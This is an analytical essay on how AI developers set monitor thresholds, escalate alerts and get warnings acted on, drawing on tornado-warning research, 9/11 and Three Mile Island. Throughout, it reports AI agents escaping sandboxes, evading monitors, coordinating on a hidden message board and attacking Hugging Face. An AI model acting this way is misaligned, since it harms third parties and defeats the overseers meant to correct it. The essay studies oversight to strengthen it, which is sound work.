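The threshold for raising an alarm determines how strong a monitor's evidence must be, but it can't improve that evidence. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the quality of the evidence from the choice of threshold. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) applies the theory to American weather forecasters.

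A forecaster might score each storm on how likely it looks to produce a tornado, and issue a warning whenever the score passes some cut-off. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores overlap, so the forecaster will make some errors, which are either false alarms or misses. A warning before a tornado is called a hit, and staying silent about a harmless storm is called a correct rejection.

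The quality of the evidence is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, measured in standard deviations and written *d′* ("d-prime"). The same arithmetic works for a monitor that scores test runs. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the results look like this:

| | Dangerous runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *d′* = 2, low cut-off | 84% | 16% |
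| *d′* = 2, high cut-off | 50% | 2% |
| *d′* = 3, middle cut-off | 93% | 7% |

Raising the cut-off from the first row to the second removes most of the false alarms but misses half of the dangerous runs. The better evidence in the third row reduces both kinds of error compared with the first row.

Both the evidence behind tornado warnings and the cut-off for issuing them have changed. Forecasters gave advance warning of 26 per cent of American tornadoes in 1986 and 67 per cent in 2002. Brooks and Correia attribute part of the improvement to better evidence, most likely from new radar, and part to forecasters who began warning on weaker evidence in the late 1990s. The share then fell from 70 per cent in 2011 to 50 per cent in 2016. False alarms also fell, while *d′* stayed about the same, which suggests that forecasters had raised their cut-off. The change began in 2012, after the calls for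 fewer false alarms that followed the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011. Forecasters also started issuing shorter warnings, which contributed to the fall in the share of tornadoes with advance warning.

In Brooks and Correia's model, cutting the share of warnings that are false by one percentage point would also cut the share of tornadoes that get a warning by about two points. Most of the additional tornadoes missed were weak, so this loss is less serious than it looks. But Brooks and Correia knew of no estimate of how much harm a missed tornado or a false alarm does, and without one nobody can work out whether the new cut-off was better than the old one.

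An AI developer that reports a drop in false alarms may have built a better monitor or just a less sensitive one. Outsiders can tell which only if the developer also publishes the share of dangerous runs the monitor catches.

### When nearly every alert is false

Suppose a developer does 100,000 runs and ten of them are heading for a serious incident. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

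| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | 999.9 | 1,009.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 98,990.1 | 98,990.2 |

Only about 1 in 100 of the detector's alerts is real. Catching every dangerous run would barely change that, because the detector already misses almost none. Reducing the share of harmless runs it wrongly flags from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make about 1 alert in 11 real, so developers of such a detector should work on its false alarms first.

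At a threshold of 0.5 per cent, the formula still favours stopping for every alert. Roughly 1,000 stops would be needless, but the 9.9 useful ones would avoid a loss equal to that from 1,980 needless stops. However, the formula treats each stop separately. A developer that stopped 1,000 runs might never finish its tests, and each further stop would do more harm than the last.

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources described escapes from sandboxes, message boards, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitors. They thought the total could grow well beyond that.

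The number is alarming, but it is not a count of serious incidents, because it includes failed attempts and some events from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the events are not known to have caused harm, although that is weak reassurance while the investigations continue. Still, many of these models probably did what the reports describe, so the reports can't all be dismissed as false alarms.

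Mills reports that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Twenty thousand incidents would be 4 per cent of 500,000 runs but only 0.4 per cent of five million. The one published rate she cites doesn't show which figure is closer, because it comes from adversarial tests. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs, but the model couldn't complete the task in these tests without escaping. The rate in ordinary runs is probably much lower.

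Reviewing 20,000 incidents for half an hour each would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of one person's work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs" and had been slower than it would have liked, Asianet Newsable reports. Reviewers could use a random sample to estimate quickly how common serious cases are, but it would be a poor way to find them all. If they checked 300 random incidents and found none serious, the true share could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or 200 of the 20,000. They would need to examine the most suspicious incidents first and take a random sample of the rest.

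### Responding in stages

A monitor can usually choose among several responses: look closer, restrict what the agents can reach, pause the run, or shut the project down. Each step costs more than the one before but prevents more of the loss, so each has its own threshold. In this invented example, the costs and losses are the additional amounts compared with the row above.

| Response | Extra cost if needless | Extra loss avoided if the danger is real | Threshold |
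|---|---|---|---|
| Look closer for an hour | 0.01 | 20 | 0.05% |
| Restrict network access | 0.2 | 80 | 0.25% |
| Pause for two days | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% |
| Shut the project down | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The threshold for a pause rises from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent, because cutting off the network would already have avoided part of the loss.

Looking closer is especially useful when most alerts are false. Suppose staff check each of the 1,010 alerts with a second method that is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. About 20 runs remain under suspicion, half of them dangerous. The developer pauses 20 runs instead of 1,010 and misses, on average, about 0.1 more dangerous runs. The benefit is much smaller if the second method tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

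This also makes the decision of 27 June less dependent on the message board. According to the table, a pause is the better choice at 9 per cent, or even 1 per cent. A responder who gave the board no weight would stay at 0.1 per cent, which is too low for a pause but high enough to justify another hour of checking. OpenAI's technical report mentions no intermediate step, such as withdrawing the agents' shared login, which the company did in July.

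The main danger of working in stages is delay. In July most of the active agents joined the attack within hours, so a long investigation could have ended after the damage was done. Staff can reduce this risk by restricting access before they investigate. The later steps also have to work. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. If automatic stops often fail, *L* is smaller than the developer thinks.

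OpenAI plans a staged system of its own. In its technical report, it promises to define which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents in separate runs, and how to respond at each level of severity. During model training, the responses range from immediate containment to fixing the problem before the next run. Under rules like these, the June message board would have triggered a response even if nobody on call thought it was dangerous.

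Responding in stages also helps when the possible harm is enormous. If an incident could do a million times as much harm as a stop, the formula favors stopping once the incident's probability exceeds about one in a million. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten-million risk in a new AI system, so the formula gives little guidance on whether to stop. Precautions that cause little disruption are still easy to justify under either estimate.

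### Adding up weak evidence

Some dangers appear as a run of slightly bad weeks, none of which would justify an alarm. Factories have used cumulative-sum charts since the 1950s to notice such changes. The monitor keeps a running total:

*S* today = the larger of 0 and (*S* before + new count − *k*)

Here *k* is an allowance set between the normal count and a worrying count. The monitor raises the alarm when *S* reaches a limit, *h*. Because *S* can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't hide a later problem.

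Suppose agents at a developer normally make two blocked attempts to reach the internet each week. Staff want to know if this rises to four, so they set *k* at 3 and *h* at 5.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Running total (*S*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | **6** |

The chart raises the alarm in week 9, although no single week looks remarkable. A rule that required seven attempts in one week would never have raised it.

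If the attempts are independent and normally average two a week, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 190 weeks and the one-week rule about once in 220. When the rate doubles, the chart takes about five weeks on average to raise the alarm, and the one-week rule takes about nine. The chart is faster for a similar number of false alarms because it also uses counts from earlier weeks.

Staff still need to adjust the counts for the number of runs, or extra runs alone could set off the alarm. The count can also stay steady while events become more serious, so staff could give serious events more weight or chart them separately.

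### Do people stop listening?

False alarms may also do harm by making people ignore the next warning. The evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed, and much of it comes from tornadoes, where about three-quarters of American warnings are false.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the strongest evidence that false alarms can make later warnings less effective. The study compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that turn out to be false. With other factors held constant, areas whose ratio was one standard deviation higher had 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more expected injuries.

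This is indirect evidence, because casualty figures don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with more false alarms may also differ in ways that the analysis missed. In *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that reducing false alarms had merit, even if it meant missing some storms. But his study had found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size on casualties. He and Sutter concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to improve detection, or the reverse.

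Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. Each ten-point increase in a county's actual false-alarm ratio was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds that people had protected themselves. People's perception of the ratio made no significant difference. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although most areas had a ratio above 50 per cent.

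It is hard to see how people could respond to false alarms they hadn't noticed. They may remember more than they can report, or the counties may differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result and note that much earlier research, including studies of hurricanes and floods, found no such effect.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the share of tornado warnings in a county that proved false did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. However, that share averaged about 87 per cent across these counties, and roughly 30 per cent of respondents lived where every warning in the previous five years had been false. Because few respondents had experienced reliable warnings,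 the survey is a weak test of whether more reliable warnings would help.

Together, these studies suggest that a cry-wolf effect is plausible for tornadoes but that its size is very uncertain. The effect may well be stronger among engineers on call, who can see many alerts in a week and usually learn which ones were false. Lim and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. An engineer who did the same would ignore most alerts from the detector in the example above, including most of the real ones. But engineers are paid to respond, and a developer can check whether they do by inserting test alerts and comparing the responses after quiet and busy weeks.

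How people explain false alarms to themselves may also matter. Some people Trainor and colleagues interviewed thought a warning could be justified even when no tornado came, while others considered such warnings mistaken or dishonest. The weather service doesn't normally tell the public that a warning was false, or why. A developer can easily tell its own staff both, and explaining why an alert was reasonable should help preserve their trust in the next one.

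### Who pays for each mistake

An unneeded stop mostly hurts the developer, through idle staff and late results, while much of the harm from a missed warning falls on others. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, described the attack as costing OpenAI millions, but Hugging Face also had to repair its systems, and private data from its users was exposed. She warned that agents might one day exploit weaknesses at a hospital or a financial institution.

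Suppose *C* is 1, the total *L* is 200, and the developer bears a tenth of *L*.

| Who decides | Cost of a needless stop | Loss counted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everyone's losses | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| A developer that counts only its own | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |

If the probability of danger is 2 per cent, the developer and the public can both read the evidence correctly and still disagree about whether to stop a test, because continuing it is in the developer's interest but not the public's. The June alert, at 9 per cent, is above both the developer's and the public's thresholds for stopping. If the message board deserves a likelihood ratio of only 10, the probability is 1 per cent, which is between the two thresholds.

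The gap can also narrow or reverse. A needless stop does the public some harm if it delays a useful product or a test that would have revealed a dangerous ability. Bad publicity and lawsuits increase the developer's share of *L*, and a company that fears them enough may stop more often than the public would want. The two sides may also disagree about the probability. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, while other AI executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour.

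The person on call may have a higher threshold for raising the alarm than the company does. If they stop a colleague's test and nothing was wrong, they get an immediate complaint, whereas letting it continue usually has no consequences because most alerts are false. OpenAI's half-hour rule reduces this problem for severe alerts, but staff still have to decide what to do about less severe ones, and the port sweep of 27 June might well have fallen into that group.

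## Getting a warning acted on

A monitor who decides a danger is serious still has to get the warning to someone who can stop the activity. That usually takes several steps, and the warning can fail at any of them.

| Step | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it on | Whoever has the information keeps it | The CIA before the September 11 attacks |
| Reach someone with authority | It stops at a lower level | OpenAI's leaders and the agents' message board |
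| Get an answer | Nobody has to reply | Bert Dunn's memo before Three Mile Island |
| Persuade | The recipient puts something else first | Two employees' e-mails to OpenAI's executives |
| Carry out the decision | The stop doesn't work | OpenAI's automatic stop on 20 September |
| Tell the people at risk | The notice comes late | An Australian Medicare portal |

If each of the six steps works 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain works about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). A second route that shares no steps with the first would raise this to about 78 per cent, but in practice a second route often ends with the same executive, so it helps less. If the person who notices the danger could stop the activity, perhaps three steps would remain (deciding, stopping and telling the people at risk), and all three would succeed about 73 per cent of the time.

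### What the CIA did not pass on

In January 2000 the CIA tracked a suspected al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, to a meeting in Malaysia and learned that he had a visa for the United States. In March it learned that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2004, found that the CIA did not tell the FBI about the visa or the flight at the time, or put the men on the watch list that border officials used. According to one internal CIA message, Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI, but the commission concluded that the evidence didn't support this. Anyone who read that message would have thought the FBI already knew. Asking the recipient to confirm receipt is an easy way to catch this kind of mistake.

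The two men went on the watch list in late August 2001, when both were already in the country. An FBI analyst asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar but marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days. A criminal investigator there wanted to join the search. Headquarters refused because it misunderstood the rules that separated intelligence work from criminal cases. The job went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. On 11 September both men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

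Other FBI offices also had relevant information. In July an agent in Phoenix recommended checking flight schools for followers of Osama bin Laden, but the managers he addressed did not see his memo until after the attacks. In August agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a flight school had alarmed his instructors. The commission thought a more urgent search might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi, and that detaining them could have disrupted the plot. Nobody can know whether it would have, but a search that started in early 2000 would have had 20 months instead of less than three weeks.

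### The e-mails to OpenAI's executives

Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told top executives by e-mail that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported this for The New York Times in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, which DT Next also carried. According to the story, the executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

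OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and recognises "a need to move faster". His quoted reply neither confirms nor denies the exchange.

The reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is fairly well supported. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' word. They are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how much of the company's security work they could see. People whose advice was rejected may also remember it as clearer than it was. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the story discloses. But OpenAI's technical report supports the substance of the warning, acknowledging that chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on the company's internal coding agents rather than on research workloads.

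The executives replied, so "ignored" is a little strong. The warning seems to have reached the right people, but they put the release date first, much as managers put the launch date ahead of the Challenger engineers' warning. Executives at a company that size probably get many general security warnings, and nobody has published how many turned out to be right.

Outsiders have also had trouble getting warnings through. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, told the Times that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such reports. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, and OpenAI then fixed the flaw. If a reporting channel works only for people with contacts inside the company, most warnings from people without them will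 be lost.

### Twelve weeks to tell a government

Access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026 shows how delays add up. It was discovered in August, and the Australian government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on the date of discovery, detection took between 44 and 74 of those days, and notification took the remaining 10 to 40.

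Nobody could have warned the government until the second period, when somebody else knew and the government did not. They may have spent some of that time checking what had happened, but a first notice can simply list what is known and what is still uncertain. With such a notice, officials could have started checking their own records while the investigation continued.

### What a usable warning contains

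In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that wrote it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He was surprised to learn that a reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. If they had had to agree on a number, they would have found the disagreement before the estimate went out.

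A usable warning also needs a specific claim, the evidence for it, what would change the estimate, the action requested and the time left. OpenAI's on-call staff could have written something like this on 27 June:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Agents in the ExploitGym test are acting outside their sandbox |
| Probability | About 9 per cent |
| Evidence | They are exchanging messages through the package server and using it to get into the rest of the network |
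| What would change the estimate | Finding an administrator account that no employee created |
| Action requested | Withdraw the agents' shared login now, and pause the test while someone searches the server |
| Time left | Unknown; we will pause the test in one hour unless you can explain the messages |

The 9 per cent comes from the invented prior and likelihood ratio used earlier. Finding an unexplained administrator account would raise the probability to about 98 per cent, using the earlier ratio of 500 and assuming that the signs are independent. Finding none would leave it just under 9 per cent, because only about 5 per cent of breakouts would involve such an account. The search could therefore show that the test had to stop, but not that it was safe to continue.

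The last two rows probably matter most. An executive can agree that monitoring should improve and then do nothing for months, but a request to withdraw one login within the hour needs a yes or a no. Stating what will happen if nobody replies also prevents people from treating silence as permission to continue. The deadline will have little effect, though, unless the person writing can carry out the stated action.

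### When other countries need to know

Some warnings need to cross borders. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding which ones. An incident can end in one of three ways:

- Escalate: governments need to coordinate a response.
- Alert: other countries should get information or help.
- Discard: no international response is needed.

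The right-hand column below applies the criteria to the July attack, which is not among the ten cases that the researchers used.

| Criterion | Question | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause it? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with weapons of mass destruction, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Arguably, the developer lost control |
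| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with recent incidents? | Yes: agents had misused the same server since spring |
| 5. Harm | Did a recognised harm occur, and was it at least "severe", the fourth of five levels? | Harm occurred, but probably below that level |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing it take international coordination? | Probably not: OpenAI could stop the runs |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Probably not |
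| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that others share? | Yes, if the worse harm that agents could have done counts as averted |

Criterion 3 applies before anyone confirms harm. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado explain that a developer may see that its model weights have been stolen but not what the thieves do with them. By the time someone else sees the harm, it may be too late to prevent more. The criterion is modeled on a World Health Organization rule that requires countries to report even one case of smallpox.

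The result for the July attack depends on what "loss of developer control" means. An assessor who thinks OpenAI lost control would escalate at once, while one who doesn't would probably reach criterion 8 and send an alert. Escalation seems better, because OpenAI could not use its power to stop the agents while it didn't know what they were doing. But Gomez and colleagues appear to apply the test strictly, since they list the agent that published an attack on a matplotlib volunteer under "loss of control" yet give that case only an alert.

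Criterion 8 works well in one of the other cases. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 e-mail addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm rated 2 or 3 out of 5, but someone with worse intentions could have caused harm rated 4 or 5, so the framework produced an alert.

The framework excludes a case that is especially relevant to warnings. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. Gomez and colleagues classify the AI as a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it, so the case fails criterion 1. The exclusion follows from the rules, but it means that a framework for passing on warnings does not cover this alleged failure to pass one on.

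The severity scale also needs work. The researchers escalated two cases, one of them a flood of sexualised deepfakes, because they assessed many small harms together. Neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm by the scale's numerical descriptions, so someone applying the numbers literally might not have escalated either. The same team designed the framework, chose the ten cases and judged the results, so others need to try it.

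The researchers sensibly left out intent because it is rarely clear early on and doesn't determine whether countries need to coordinate. But the framework could not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after it was over.

### Stopping first and explaining later

OpenAI's half-hour rule for severe alerts is more promising than giving on-call staff more authority, because it makes stopping the default. More authority would not have helped the on-call staff on 27 June, because they saw no need to stop the test.

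OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something concerning. If staff then take the full half-hour to investigate, a dangerous run could last about an hour after detection. That would have been fast enough on 8 July, when agents needed about three hours to reach the internet, but only if a monitor had detected them early. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the person on call doesn't respond to the page.

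Toyota's factories use a similar default. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line stops. This works partly because most stops are short. OpenAI says it is developing tools for halting one test without affecting others, and improving them could make its stops less disruptive. The stop also has to work, and OpenAI's automatic stop failed on 20 September.

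In its technical report, OpenAI also promises a central process that brings alignment, safety and security staff together and establishes who can pause work, isolate systems, notify people affected and approve a restart. Much of this process was still only planned in August. Establishing who can approve a restart would have mattered on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests without its leaders understanding the message board. A rule that every team involved must list its unanswered questions before a restart might have brought the board to their attention.

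### Protection for people who speak up

In September OpenAI announced that any employee may flag a suspected incident for its safety and alignment teams to review. Fried and Sabin report that straightforward cases should become public within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases may take longer. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident but are overruled can go to senior leadership.

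This could shorten the long delays before the public hears about incidents. It would do less for the two employees who e-mailed executives, because their concern was a weakness in monitoring, not an incident, and senior leaders had already heard it. The board's safety committee would be a more independent place to appeal, since its members don't have to get a model out on time.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report, not proof. But a general complaint about weak monitoring might not qualify, and the law might not cover an engineer in an unrelated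 job.

Protection from punishment also doesn't oblige anyone to answer. The Times story describes employees whose concerns were brushed aside or acted on too slowly, not employees who lost their jobs. Another part of SB 53 comes closer to solving that problem by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This schedule is useful for a problem that builds up over months, but far too slow for a concern about a test that is running now.

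### Who gets to investigate

Independent investigators can find out which warnings a company received and what it did with them, if they are allowed to ask. METR published its proposals for such inquiries on 28 July and agreed terms with OpenAI the next day. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and examine the worst in depth, with outsiders leading the inquiry or at least reviewing it thoroughly. In August, METR obtained something much narrower.

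| What METR proposed | What it had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| See complete records | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search training data for the origins of the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

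OpenAI told the investigators that by then its own researchers couldn't use the research model either. Redwood Research lists the seven questions the inquiry could cover. OpenAI asked for one of them, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair and the answer was useful, but of the seven it was the most likely to shift attention from the models to the test. The private report to OpenAI had over 100 quotations from the agents' raw chains of thought. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30, and METR paraphrased others.

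Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company that built the model also chose the investigators and what they saw. They quote one investigator, Ajeya Cotra, agreeing that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite outsiders in. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the METR report called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

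The critics are right about the terms, but if METR had refused them, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account. The terms also improved as OpenAI supplied more data. The investigators' understanding of the agents' aims changed greatly on their last visit, which is a good reason to give future investigators broad access from the start.

The NTSB can investigate without being invited and can subpoena evidence. Manufacturers help it establish the facts but take no part in its analysis. Its conclusions can't be used in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide what they know. The board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but it can ask why a warning went unanswered, a question METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover.

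Regular access could help outsiders spot trouble before an incident. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* recommends that Congress require periodic assessments modeled on METR's earlier pilot with four developers, and that companies have no right to approve the final report. Some voluntary steps have followed. On 20 October METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, and its November agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest training run. But the reported terms don't mention any power to stop the run, so if METR sees a danger, it will still have to persuade OpenAI to act.
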